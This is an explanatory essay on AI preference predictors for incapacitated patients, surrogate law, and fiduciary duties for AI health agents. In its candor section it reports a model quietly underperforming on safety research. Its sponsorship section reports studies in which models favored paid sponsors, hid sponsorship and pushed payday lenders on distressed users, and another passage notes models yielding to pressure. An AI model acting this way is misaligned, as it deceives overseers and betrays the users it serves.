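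Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead. It would search the patient's writing for passages relevant to the decision and show them word for word, with their date, source and context. It would also sort them by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and clinicians would then decide what the passages mean.

Earp and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a language model can give reasons for its prediction, which people can check. In an example they quote, a predictor cites an email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. But this example supports Marchegiani's position more than theirs, because the email provides all the support for the prediction. Language models can also invent sources, so somebody would have to find the original anyway.

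A better reply is that relevance comes in degrees. Ruth may never have written about ventilators, but over ten years she may have made two hundred small remarks about hospitals, pain, her late sister and being a burden. No single remark would settle the question, and Daniel could not read them all in an afternoon. A model might find a pattern in them that the ten best quotations would not show. Experiments are needed to test whether it can do so reliably, and until someone runs them, the retriever is the safer tool.

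The retriever also fits section 17 better, because a sentence Ruth wrote is evidence of a wish she actually had. But whoever designs the search decides which passages Daniel sees, so he should be able to run his own searches and read the text around each quotation.

### When people treat a number as final

Suppose a predictor estimates a 78 percent chance that Ruth would refuse a ventilator, and Daniel thinks she would accept one. He may feel he needs an unusually good reason to go against the prediction, even though nobody has ordered him to follow it.

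Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect this to happen. Courts have ranked substituted judgment above best interests, so a clinical team might feel legally bound by a tool that seems to provide the patient's own judgment. A direct, quantitative answer also appeals to people struggling with a painful choice. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe a woman on a ventilator whose kidneys are failing. Her children think dialysis won't help her, but the predictor recommends it based on old Facebook posts. The children have seen her decline since then, and they know she liked to seem cheerful to her friends. The prediction could make their decision harder.

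Earp and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that people might give a predictor too much weight, since language models can sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. They suggested that a predictor should report its uncertainty. In 2026 they added that using one would be optional, and that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors. Disagreeing with the predictor might even be useful if it led Daniel to notice that he was thinking about his own fear of losing her.

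Making the tool optional does not help much once the doctor has seen the result. Daniel can decline to look at the number in Ruth's chart, but the doctor will still know it. The order of events matters more. Daniel should first tell the doctor what he thinks Ruth would want and why, and the doctor should write it down. Only then should they look at the prediction together. If Daniel changes his mind, the record will show what changed it.

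The wording matters too, because "Ruth would refuse (78%)" makes the number in brackets easy to ignore. If a population predictor produced the figure, it would be more accurate to report that about 78 of 100 people like Ruth would refuse and 22 would accept. Daniel would then have to consider whether she is one of the 22, which he might know.

### What surrogates and patients want

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Most had known the patient for at least 20 years. The researchers described a population predictor and asked whether it should exist and how people should use it.

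Twenty-one of the 26 supported the idea moderately or strongly, provided that it made surrogates more accurate. A woman deciding for her husband compared it to a road map that would give her a starting point. Another liked that many other people had contributed to it, because that would make her feel less alone. Some recommended it for other people but not for themselves, because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted. Confident relatives are often wrong, so some of them were probably among the people it would have helped most.

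Two of the opponents thought that a surrogate should choose what is medically best, whatever the patient would have chosen. Another was alarmed by the word "algorithm" and feared discrimination.

Although the predictor had support, 24 of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it. They reasoned that surrogates carry the responsibility and should therefore have the authority. Five worried that someone might use a predictor to deny patients expensive care.

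Patients appear to see things differently. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 percent would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2 percent would not. Howard and colleagues cite other research in which most patients cared more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their relatives stress, and conclude that most patients would want an accurate predictor used even if their surrogate objected.

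The interviews come from a small convenience sample, and both studies asked about a tool that nobody had used, so people may feel differently when a real prediction contradicts them. But the disagreement is plausible, and section 17 partly resolves it. The Act gives Daniel the final say only so that he can carry out Ruth's wishes. He may therefore reject a prediction because he has better evidence of what she wanted, but not because he would rather decide by his own values.

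Ruth can settle the rest herself by writing on her form that Daniel should consult a predictor, that he may ignore it, or that nobody should run one. Howard and colleagues recommend that patients and surrogates discuss this in advance, and that patients consider naming a different surrogate if they can't agree.

### Predictions in best-interests decisions

Most of the debate is about substituted judgment. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors for best-interests decisions as well. For the sake of argument, they accept a very strong version of the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. They argue that a predictor could still make best-interests decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. Such decisions are common in intensive care, so the benefit could be large.

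The proposal is clever because the main weakness of population data, that it describes people in general rather than the individual patient, becomes almost a strength. When nobody knows what a patient wanted, ethicists often ask what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. Data on what people do prefer is relevant to that question, and probably better than one tired doctor's impression. Weissglass and colleagues call this use a "safe harbour", in which developers could improve predictors and answer the remaining technical questions without much controversy.

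Relying on predictions of what most people would prefer may be less safe than its supporters hope. Most people's preferences are a guide to what is good for a particular patient, but the two can differ. A majority might refuse a treatment because they overestimate how bad life with a disability would be. The Uniform Act also limits how much weight a prediction could have, because the patient's present expressions must come first. If a woman with advanced dementia smiles and eats well after each dialysis session, a finding that most people like her would refuse dialysis should not outweigh her response.

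### From evidence to decision-maker

Proposals for using predictors differ mainly in how much power they give the predictor. Rid and Wendler set out three roles, which Funer and Hempeler summarize as a discussion aid, a weak default and a strong default. *Robot Surrogates* (2026), Pope's announcement of a conference talk, adds the role of resolving conflicts between relatives. *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence* (Hubbard and Greenblum, 2020) goes furthest, arguing that AI should take precedence over family.

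| Role | What happens | Who proposes or defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The surrogate and clinicians consider the prediction and may reject it. | Earp and colleagues, at least at first; Marchegiani would show the patient's own words instead |
| Weak default | Clinicians follow the prediction unless the surrogate objects. | Rid and Wendler, as one option; Howard and colleagues, as a possibility |
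| Strong default | Clinicians follow the prediction unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. | Rid and Wendler, as one option |
| Tie-breaker | The prediction helps to resolve a dispute between relatives. | Pope |
| Decision-maker | The prediction determines the treatment. | Hubbard and Greenblum, if AI is more accurate and less biased than family |

A weak default would help a surrogate who has no idea what the patient wanted and welcomes a suggestion, but it would suit Daniel less well if he was too intimidated to object. A strong default would change the law, because Daniel would have to convince the doctor that his reasons were compelling, whereas the Uniform Act gives him the decision. The drafters wanted surrogates to act as a check on clinicians, which is one reason they refused to let physicians choose among a patient's relatives. A hospital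 would weaken that check if it both ran the predictor and judged Daniel's reasons.

The tie-breaker fills a gap in the law. Suppose Ruth had never signed her form and also had a daughter, and the two children disagreed about a ventilator. As default surrogates of equal rank, they would each have a vote. The Uniform Act has the clinician follow the majority and, if the vote is even, look for other members of the same class who haven't given a view. If the children are still tied, the Act leaves the decision to other state law, which may mean going to court.

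A prediction might persuade one of the children and spare everyone a hearing. But if it were binding, it would decide the cases where people who knew Ruth well had found the evidence most balanced. Some critics to whom Earp and colleagues respond argue that a predictor used to settle disputes should clearly outperform surrogates, and that seems right. It would be reasonable to let the children agree in advance to accept the result. Otherwise, whoever decides should treat the prediction as one more piece of evidence.

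A similar risk arises when there is only one relative. The Uniform Act lets a clinician pass over a default surrogate who won't follow the patient's wishes and turn to the next person in line. A doctor might treat a relative's disagreement with a predictor as proof of such a failure. The disagreement alone doesn't prove that, so the doctor should have to point to something the patient said or did.

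Knowing what the patient wanted is only one of the reasons for having a surrogate, so accurate prediction would not be enough to replace one. If it were the only reason, relatives should give way to anything that predicted the patient's wishes more accurately. Many patients may partly accept that reasoning. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent continued to put family involvement first once they had learned that relatives often don't know their preferences. But Daniel can also question the diagnosis, ask for a second opinion, notice that his mother is frightened and change his mind the next morning. Someone would have to do all that even if the prediction were perfect, and current law would not let the software be the surrogate anyway.

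### Patients with no surrogate

Those reasons are much weaker when the patient has no one like Daniel. Clinicians call patients "unrepresented" when they lack capacity and have no directive that settles the matter, no proxy, and no relative or friend who can decide.

The Uniform Act is meant to keep this group small. Its list of default surrogates ends with any adult who has shown special care and concern for the patient and is familiar with the patient's values. The neighbor who called Ruth's ambulance might qualify if they had been close for years. When nobody qualifies, who decides varies. *Robot Surrogates* lists a hospital committee, a single physician and a public guardian as possible decision-makers. All are strangers to the patient, so they are even less likely than relatives to choose what the patient would have. Pope concludes that AI has greater relative value for these patients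 than for those with surrogates, and asks whether it should guide the decision-maker, set a default or make the decision itself.

Paramedics find a 68-year-old man unconscious at home. After two weeks on a ventilator, he is awake at times but cannot understand his choices. His doctors want to know whether to perform a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that would let him stay on the ventilator longer. A social worker finds no family or friends.

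A predictor as accurate as the average relative would give this man an estimate of his wishes that he otherwise would not have. Earp and colleagues make this point, and it is the best reason for building one. The software would not displace a son, and the hospital would not have to choose between a prediction and a son's lifelong knowledge of him.

But the same isolation makes a prediction harder to produce and to check. One surrogate whom Howard and colleagues interviewed asked how accurate the information could be if nobody close to the patient was there to supply it. A personalized predictor also needs permission to read the patient's messages. Earp and colleagues suggest that a surrogate could give it, but this patient has no surrogate. They also list using only public information, going ahead without consent, or not proceeding, and take no position on which is right. For a man who never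 consented, a hospital should start with the medical records it may already use and ask a court before searching his phone.

A weak default is acceptable for Ruth because Daniel can object. This patient has nobody to object, so the default would become the decision, even if the hospital's policy describes it as guidance. The concern that predictors could be used to deny expensive care is also most serious for him, because a long stay in intensive care is costly and no relative would ask questions.

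An unrepresented patient therefore needs a human decision-maker from outside the treating team, such as a guardian or an independent committee member. That person should consider the evidence in the order section 17 sets. Suppose a clinic note from two years ago records that the patient watched his brother spend months on a ventilator and told the nurse he would refuse the same. His own wish should outweigh a finding that 70 of 100 similar people would accept the tracheostomy.

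If there is no such note, the guardian decides based on the patient's best interests. The guardian should spend time at the bedside before reading the prediction. The patient may pull at the tube whenever he wakes, or grip the nurse's hand and relax when she explains that it is helping him breathe. These signs are ambiguous, since people also pull at tubes because of pain or delirium, and the team should treat both before giving the signs much weight. The prediction then gives the guardian some idea of what people in the patient's position tend to want.

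Sometimes there is no note or sign of what the patient wants, and no time to wait for one. The prediction may then be the best guide available. A guardian who follows it should record that it came from other people's answers, so that the doctors will ask the patient again if he wakes up able to reply.

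## Loyalty, care and conflicts of interest

Anyone who decides for a patient must use that power for the patient's sake. The law enforces this through fiduciary duty, a duty to act with loyalty and care for someone who depends on you. Under section 17 of the Uniform Act, proxies and default surrogates owe this duty whenever they exercise, or claim to exercise, a power over the patient's care. If Daniel had posed as Ruth's decision-maker last spring, while she still had capacity, he would have owed her this duty even though he had no authority.

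### What each duty requires

In its comment on section 17, the Uniform Law Commission divides fiduciary duty into care and loyalty. Care means "reasonable care, diligence, and prudence". Loyalty means putting the patient's wishes and interests first, even if the surrogate would prefer otherwise. Sitkoff (2024) finds both duties in every fiduciary relationship, usually as broad standards with narrower rules for common situations.

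The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains many of the narrower rules for ordinary agents. The *Restatement*'s Reporter, or chief drafter, was DeMott, whose *Disloyal Agents* (2007) separates an agent's duties of loyalty, such as refusing side payments, from duties of performance, such as following instructions. The last column of the table shows how Ruth's AI agent could fall short of each duty.

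| Duty | What it requires | A failure in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the patient's benefit, not for your own or a third party's | The AI agent favors a clinic that pays its deployer. |
| Care | Work with the competence and diligence normal for the role | It books a clinic without checking her insurance. |
| Obedience | Stay within your authority and follow lawful instructions | She asks for a morning visit, and it books an afternoon with a better-rated doctor. |
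| Candor | Make a reasonable effort to tell the patient facts that matter to the task | It leaves out that it searched only some of the clinics in town. |
| Confidentiality | Do not use or share the patient's information for other purposes | The deployer uses her diagnosis to sell advertising. |
| Acting in person | Do not hand the task to someone else without permission | It passes her search to another company's AI agent. |

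Loyalty and care are easy to confuse because disloyal people often do bad work too, but an agent can do good work and still be disloyal. DeMott gives an example from the *Restatement*. The owner of a racehorse pays a jockey $500 to ride it. A gambler who has bet on the horse promises the jockey another $5,000 if it wins, and neither of them tells the owner. The horse wins, but the jockey has still breached the duty of loyalty, even though everyone wanted the horse to win. The owner may also have wanted to spare the horse for later races, and the promise of $5,000 could affect how the jockey interpreted the owner's instructions.

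The standard of care is harder to set for AI agents, because nobody yet knows what is normal for them. If most AI agents fail to check insurance, a deployer could argue that its own agent's failure was normal. It would be better to compare a booking agent with a competent medical secretary. In England, according to QualitySolicitors' *Acting as an attorney or deputy*, an unpaid proxy must take as much care as they would over their own life, and a paid one must take more. A deployer that earns money from Ruth's bookings looks more like the paid proxy.

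An obedient agent must sometimes do what it would advise against. If Ruth wants the cardiologist who treated her late sister, the AI agent can tell her that another doctor has more experience with heart failure, but it should then book the one she asked for.

Candor covers the quality of the agent's own work as well as outside facts. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing that it had. Ruth could not detect a fault like that by reading a confident summary of her options. *Knowledge in Fiduciary Relations* lists a requirement to inquire alongside candor, and a deployer would need to meet both, because it can't disclose weaknesses it never tested for.

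The duty of confidentiality would make the most immediate difference to Ruth, because HIPAA doesn't protect her records once they are in the deployer's app. Section 8.05 of the *Restatement* forbids an agent to use a principal's confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's, even if it never promised confidentiality.

### Independence from the institution

Section 8 of the Uniform Act bars anyone who owns, operates, works for or contracts with a nursing home from acting as proxy for a resident who lacks capacity. Section 14 does the same for default surrogates. States can extend the rule to assisted-living and similar facilities. Family members, the resident's live-in partner and the partner's descendants are exempt, so a nursing aide may decide for her own mother.

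The Uniform Law Commission reasons that nursing-home residents come to depend heavily on the facility, so whoever makes decisions for them should be independent of it. A proxy may have to complain about neglect or move the resident elsewhere, and an employee who did this would be acting against their employer. The Commission says it does not regard staff as "inherently suspicious" and that they can form strong, caring bonds with residents.

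The rule doesn't cover hospitals, so a nurse at Ruth's hospital could be her proxy. The drafters probably saw less danger there because few people live in a hospital. The rule doesn't cover AI agents either, since they cannot be proxies. But the reason for the rule applies to any AI agent whose supplier could gain from the patient's decision.

A hospital's AI agent can safely find Ruth's test results or move her appointment, because she and the hospital want the same thing. Their interests may differ when she is considering a complaint, a second opinion elsewhere or another night in the hospital. An insurer's AI agent is useful for finding a cardiologist in her plan, since she and the insurer want to avoid an out-of-network bill. But if the insurer refuses to pay for a scan, its agent should not handle her appeal, because the insurer is then the adverse party, and section 8.03 of the *Restatement*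 forbids an agent to deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party.

A company that sells care has a reason to recommend its own clinics. Amazon, for example, offers patients a health assistant and owns One Medical. This doesn't show that the assistant steers patients to One Medical, but they should know about the connection before they ask the assistant to recommend a doctor.

An agent that serves both sides can also face a conflict that good faith can't resolve. DeMott describes an English case, *Hilton v. Barker Booth & Eastwood* (2005), in which one law firm represented both the seller and the buyer of a site. The firm knew that the buyer had recently left prison after a conviction for fraud. It could not tell the seller without being disloyal to the buyer, or stay silent without failing the seller. A similar conflict would arise if one company ran both Ruth's AI agent and her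 clinic's, and learned from the clinic that its best cardiologist was about to resign. Ruth would want to know this before booking, and the clinic would want it kept quiet.

The nursing-home rule covers contractors, and a rule for AI agents should too. Otherwise a hospital could hire a software company to run its AI agent and describe the agent as independent. The family exception is harder to apply to AI agents. It seems to assume that a daughter's attachment to her mother will outweigh her loyalty to her employer, and a company has no such attachment to a patient.

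A complete ban on AI agents supplied by hospitals and insurers would hurt patients who have no other agent. It would be enough to keep these agents out of decisions about whether to use, leave or challenge the hospital or insurer that supplies them.

### Tests of AI assistants with sponsors

An AI agent with no link to a hospital or insurer may still have advertisers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Two studies have since tested whether sponsorship changes what AI models recommend, though the models were recommending flights rather than clinics.

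In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models recommend flights for a booking company with sponsorship deals. The instructions encouraged the models to favor sponsored airlines but did not require it. In the main test, each model chose between two comparable flights, and the one on a sponsored airline cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

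The models recommended the sponsored flight 64 percent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 percent of the time to those who seemed poor. Raising the airline's commission had a less consistent effect than changing the user's wealth, perhaps partly because many models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate had little room to rise. Still, this result suggests that a small commission may be enough to create the problem.

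In another test, the user had already chosen a flight without a sponsor, but many models brought up the sponsored one. The results show that an assistant can avoid lying and still not be candid. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average.

Telling a model to serve only the customer helped in many cases, but not reliably. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. A deployer therefore can't show that its software is loyal just by pointing to an instruction to be loyal.

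Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. On average, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time and the OpenAI models 53 percent. When the user first asked, in one sentence, for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1 percent and zero. A deployer could show the table by default so that patients wouldn't have to know to ask for it.

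A table would probably help less with clinics than with flights. The two flights differed mainly in price, which is easy to show in a table, but patients care about things that are harder to measure, such as whether a doctor listens. A table also can't help if the sponsor's product is itself harmful. When Maier and colleagues tested whether the models would promote payday lenders to users in financial distress, the OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. The medical equivalent might be a sponsored clinic that sells unproven treatments to people with cancer.

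These studies show what models do when a company tells them to favor sponsors, but they don't show that any real health assistant favors sponsors. The results can also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time in the second study, well below its rate in the first. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI had probably changed the model between the studies.

Consumer law already covers the worst case, hidden advertising. A Federal Trade Commission policy quoted in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) treats promotional messages as deceptive if consumers can't recognize them as advertising and take them for impartial advice. But loyalty requires more than this policy does, because the policy is about concealment. A deployer could comply by labeling the sponsored clinic and still put that clinic first.

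### Ruth's choice of three clinics

Suppose Ruth's new cardiologist moves away, and she asks her AI agent to book "a good heart doctor, not too far, in the morning". The agent finds three clinics that take her insurance and would charge her the same copayment.

| Clinic | Next morning visit | Travel time | Other facts | Payment to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | 9 days | 10 minutes | General cardiology | None |
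| Lakeside | 4 days | 35 minutes | General cardiology | $60 per new patient |
| Northgate | 20 days | 15 minutes | Has a heart-failure nurse | None |

Lakeside could be the right choice. If Ruth's ankles are swelling, seeing someone in four days may matter more than avoiding a long bus ride. But the $60 gives the deployer a reason to interpret "not too far" generously, just as the gambler's promise gave the jockey a reason to push the horse.

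Under section 8.02 of the *Restatement*, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with work for the principal. Section 8.06 makes an exception if the principal consents. If the deployer owed Ruth this duty, it would have to turn down the $60 or get her consent after telling her every fact that would reasonably affect her judgment. Her consent would have to cover this particular booking, or a specified type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course.

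DeMott adds that open-ended advance consent to disloyalty has no effect, so a line in the terms of service about "compensation from partners" would not count as consent. A clear notice at sign-up that some clinics pay $60 per booking might be enough, but the AI agent should repeat it when Lakeside comes up, because Ruth will probably have forgotten it by then.

Disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and some patients may trust a company more for admitting to it. The deployer should therefore also keep payment data away from the software that ranks the clinics. It could check for leaks by rerunning a thousand past searches with the paying clinics switched and seeing whether the order changes. This test would miss a subtler bias, because if paying clinics tend to have more open appointments, a deployer could help them by giving a short wait more weight than distance. Ruth should be able to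 see and change the weights.

Real booking services have a conflict of interest that fair ranking can't fix. Doctors pay Zocdoc a fee for new patients, so a clinic that won't pay may never appear among the options. An AI agent that books through such a service should tell Ruth that its search was limited and offer to call other clinics. Because the fee applies only to new patients, everyone who shares in it also has a reason to suggest changing doctors. If Ruth is happy with her cardiologist, her AI agent should not raise the idea.

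### Who could owe Ruth these duties

A court can't hold software responsible, so someone else has to owe the duties. The deployer is the best candidate. In this example, it agreed to take Lakeside's money, wrote the terms, and can change the ranking at any time. It may deny in its terms that it is Ruth's agent, but a legislature could borrow from section 17 and impose the duties by statute on any company that purports to act for a patient.

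Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the company that develops an AI system owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candor because it has discretionary control over the system's behavior, its memory and how it keeps users engaged. Lange also holds that these obligations apply even if no user has come to harm, which matches the rule in the jockey's case.

If one company both builds and runs Ruth's AI agent, Lange's argument applies to it directly. If the deployer rents a model from another company, that developer may not know of Lakeside. But it still affects how often the agent favors a sponsor, since Wu and colleagues found that models given the same instructions did so at very different rates. It would make sense for the deployer to owe Ruth loyalty, and for the developer to owe care in testing for this tendency and candor about the results.

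A licensed human, such as a nurse or pharmacist, already has professional duties and can lose their license for breaching them. A pharmacist could usefully review every refill request that doesn't match Ruth's current prescriptions. Supervising everything is less realistic, because a nurse who approves 400 bookings in an eight-hour day has just over a minute for each and may be blamed for decisions that nobody really checked. The nurse would also need to be independent of any company that profits from the bookings.

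The remaining option is to build loyal behavior into the software, which Erickson (2026) calls "fiduciary design" in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* The software would disclose a conflict at the top of its message, or decline to advise if the conflict was serious enough. It would ask about privacy preferences at the start of a conversation, admit uncertainty and sometimes challenge the user. It would not try to prolong conversations at the expense of the user's well-being. Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) reports that Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross propose a research agenda for financial advice that includes "compliance modules".

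Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't have duties by arguing that conversational AI takes on an adviser's role across many parts of a person's life, and that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. The second point is enough on its own, because Ruth doesn't need her software to be loyal in any deep sense if the company behind it has to answer for what it recommends.

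Design rules and legal duties work better together. A deployer can remove a design rule in its next update, and a duty of loyalty alone doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Sitkoff finds that fiduciary law generally combines broad duties with specific rules so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. For Ruth's deployer, the broad duty would be loyalty, and the specific rules could include disclosing every payment and keeping payments out of the ranking.

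### Shareholders and labels

One objection to making a company a fiduciary is that it has to serve its owners. DeMott notes that directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so a director might say that turning down Lakeside's $60 would be disloyal to them.

This objection is legally weak. The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the company would owe Ruth a separate duty, much as it owes wages to its staff. Directors don't betray shareholders by having the company meet its legal obligations. Law firms and medical practices have owners too, and Erickson points out that they manage to operate under fiduciary duties.

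The objection is stronger as a prediction about behavior. A company that earns $60 for each patient it steers will be tempted, since steering 10,000 patients a year would bring in $600,000 and no single patient loses enough to sue. A flat subscription would remove much of the temptation, but patients who can't pay for one would lose a free service. For them, an AI agent with disclosed payments and blind ranking is probably better than none.

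Another worry is that a company could use the word "fiduciary" in its advertisements, disclaim the duty in its terms and change nothing else. Patients would be worse off, because they would check less. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* partly addresses this by testing loyalty as observable behavior, with 40 consumer scenarios in its April 2026 run. It also discusses how terms of service shift risk, and how companies could commit by contract to particular loyal behaviors. Tests like these could show whether a deployer deserves the label, if the deployer doesn't write them or see them in advance.

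The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* describes a report in which Sally Hubbard gives policymakers a choice between making sure that AI agents work for users and making sure that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. The second option is a reasonable minimum for buying shoes, but it is less adequate for a 74-year-old with heart failure, who may understand that the company has other interests and still have no practical way to check its advice.

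### Bills on loyalty

State lawmakers introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the main requirements of such bills into six groups: transparency, age checks, content safety, professional licensing, data protection, and liability. Loyalty is not one of them, though some data-protection rules would overlap with confidentiality.

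There are exceptions. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists a North Carolina bill, SB 624, under "Duty of Loyalty", but records no progress since its introduction in 2025. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that U.S. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents that would have to operate like fiduciaries. Warner's proposal comes closest to what Ruth needs because it concerns AI agents, not only chatbots.

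*NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators* (Keckley, 2026) describes a different approach, a New York bill that would make chatbot owners and operators liable when their chatbots give advice that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The bill might help a patient whose chatbot misdiagnosed her, but it would do little about a biased list of clinics, because recommending a cardiologist doesn't require a license.

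### When a surrogate lets an AI choose

Daniel owes Ruth these duties himself when he acts as her proxy, and AI gives him a new way to breach them. Suppose Ruth catches pneumonia and loses capacity again. At two in the morning a physician asks Daniel whether she should go on a ventilator if she gets worse. He types her history into a chatbot, asks what to do, and gives the physician its answer.

Fiduciaries generally have to act in person. In England, according to the law firm George Ide LLP, the UK government's *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* confirms that a proxy has a duty not to delegate unless authorized. The code is guidance, but anyone who departs from it should expect to have to give good reasons.

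The Uniform Act has no rule as clear as this. Section 18 does not expressly let a proxy delegate, and section 20 lets the patient, rather than the proxy, name alternates. Section 17 requires a best-interests decision to follow the surrogate's determination of what is best, which suggests that Daniel has to make that determination himself.

Ordinary agency law doesn't fit this case well. Under section 3.15 of the *Restatement*, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and remains responsible for what the subagent does. That rule would apply if Ruth's deployer passed her search to another company. But Daniel's chatbot is legally only a tool, so he hasn't appointed anyone. His problem is that there may be no person who made the decision.

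A surrogate can ask for advice without delegating the decision. Surrogates rely on doctors' advice all the time, and a conscientious son might use a chatbot to learn what weeks on a ventilator are like or to prepare questions. Relying on advice becomes improper delegation when he stops judging it. A practical test is whether he can explain the decision by what he knows about Ruth and would have rejected an answer that didn't fit that knowledge.

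By that test, Daniel does nothing wrong if the chatbot suggests refusing the ventilator and he agrees because she has always dreaded ending up in an institution. He fails the test if he repeats the chatbot's answer without thinking about her, and he would fail it more clearly if he had an AI agent reply to the hospital's consent requests while he was at work.

Even if the software predicts Ruth's wishes better than Daniel does, he still has to judge its answer. He can defend his decision to follow it if the software has six years of her own words and he has read the passages it relies on.

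Ruth could use a health-care instruction to widen or narrow Daniel's options, for example by allowing him to ask an AI for advice or forbidding it. If she wrote that he must do whatever the AI recommends, she would in effect be appointing software as her proxy, and it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

Daniel's other duties also apply to the consultation. He should leave out Ruth's name and anything the chatbot doesn't need, and he should find out who runs it, because a hospital that runs its own chatbot has an interest in the answer. He should also be wary of arguing with it. Some models change their advice when caregivers press for a particular treatment, so after a few rounds the advice may just reflect his own preference.

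The physician can deal with much of this by asking Daniel for his own reasons. If Daniel can say only that the chatbot recommended it, the physician should give him more time, or have a nurse talk it through with him, before treating the question as settled.

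## How a patient can withdraw authority

Appointing Daniel required a signature and a witness, but Ruth can dismiss him by telling a nurse that she no longer wants him to decide for her. Under section 15 of the Uniform Act, any act that clearly shows a patient's intent to revoke is enough, including a spoken statement to a health-care professional. Ruth can also revoke in part, for example by withdrawing an instruction about feeding tubes but keeping Daniel as her proxy.

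A later directive overrides an earlier one only where the two conflict. If Ruth signs a new form naming her neighbor as proxy, Daniel's appointment ends, but if the form only refuses dialysis, Daniel remains her proxy.

A spouse's appointment can end without the patient revoking it. A husband appointed to decide for his wife loses that power when either of them files for divorce, they agree in writing to separate, or he has abandoned her for more than a year. She can state in her directive that he should keep the power anyway.

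New York also accepts a spoken revocation, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 2985 Revocation*, but it ends a spouse's appointment only at divorce or legal separation, not at filing. It differs more on capacity, because it presumes every adult competent to revoke unless a court has ruled otherwise. A physician's finding of incapacity therefore can't stop a patient from revoking. Under a companion section on FindLaw, a patient's objection to a proxy's decision also prevails unless a court has ruled that the patient lacks capacity.

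England's rules are much more formal. Section 13 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets a patient revoke a lasting power of attorney only while she has capacity to do so. The government's guidance, *When a lasting power of attorney ends*, tells her to send the Office of the Public Guardian the original document and a signed, witnessed deed of revocation. This procedure leaves little doubt about what she wanted, but it is demanding for someone in a hospital bed. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* list events that end the power without a deed: the proxy's death, resignation or loss of capacity, and, unless the document provides otherwise, the end of a marriage between proxy and patient.

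### Dismissal by a confused patient

Suppose Ruth is delirious again and becomes convinced that Daniel is stealing from her. If he were only a default surrogate, she could disqualify him under section 14, even if she lacked capacity, by making clear in words or otherwise that she doesn't want him to decide for her.

But she appointed him, so section 15 applies. She can't revoke his appointment if a clinician has found that she lacks the capacity to revoke it. If she objects, a second professional has to confirm the finding. The finding must be specifically about her capacity to revoke. The Uniform Law Commission gives the example of a patient who can't understand a complex medical decision but can still revoke her sister's appointment as proxy, because she knows that they have fallen out and she no longer wants her sister in that role.

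Signing the form therefore made Daniel harder for Ruth to remove. If he were only her default surrogate, she could disqualify him even on the worst day of her delirium. Because she appointed him as her proxy, he would keep making decisions even if she objected that day.

The drafters defend the rule for default surrogates by arguing that patients without capacity may feel strongly uncomfortable with a particular person, and that the law should respect this whatever their cognitive disability. They don't say why appointed proxies should be treated differently, but one reason is that Ruth chose Daniel for exactly the time when she could not think clearly. If delirium could undo that choice, the appointment would fail when she most needed it. Ruth would not have chosen a default surrogate, so removing one would not override a choice she had made.

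But Ruth's fear is just as real whether or not she signed a form, and a patient who can't explain her suspicion may still be right. New York's rule protects her better if Daniel is stealing, but if he isn't, a hospital there may have to stop following a devoted son's instructions until a judge rules.

The rule for default surrogates suits Ruth's AI agent better than the rule for Daniel does, even though she chose both. She signed up for the AI agent to run errands, not to protect her earlier judgment from her later confusion. If she stops it, a nurse or Daniel can take over most of the errands, and she can switch the agent back on when she recovers. A deployer should therefore obey "stop" even from a patient who is plainly confused.

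Stopping the AI agent should pause it without deleting the patient's records or cancelling her appointments, because she may want both later. A confused patient should be able to switch the agent off, but not to switch it on or give it new permissions.

This rule can harm people with dementia, who may reject an AI agent they rely on for dialysis reminders. Other people could also exploit it. For example, a nursing home might encourage a resident to reject an AI agent that keeps asking about missed medicines. The deployer should therefore immediately notify a contact the patient chose in advance that the agent has stopped, and list the tasks it will no longer do. The contact can then arrange the dialysis reminders another way.

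### Ulysses clauses

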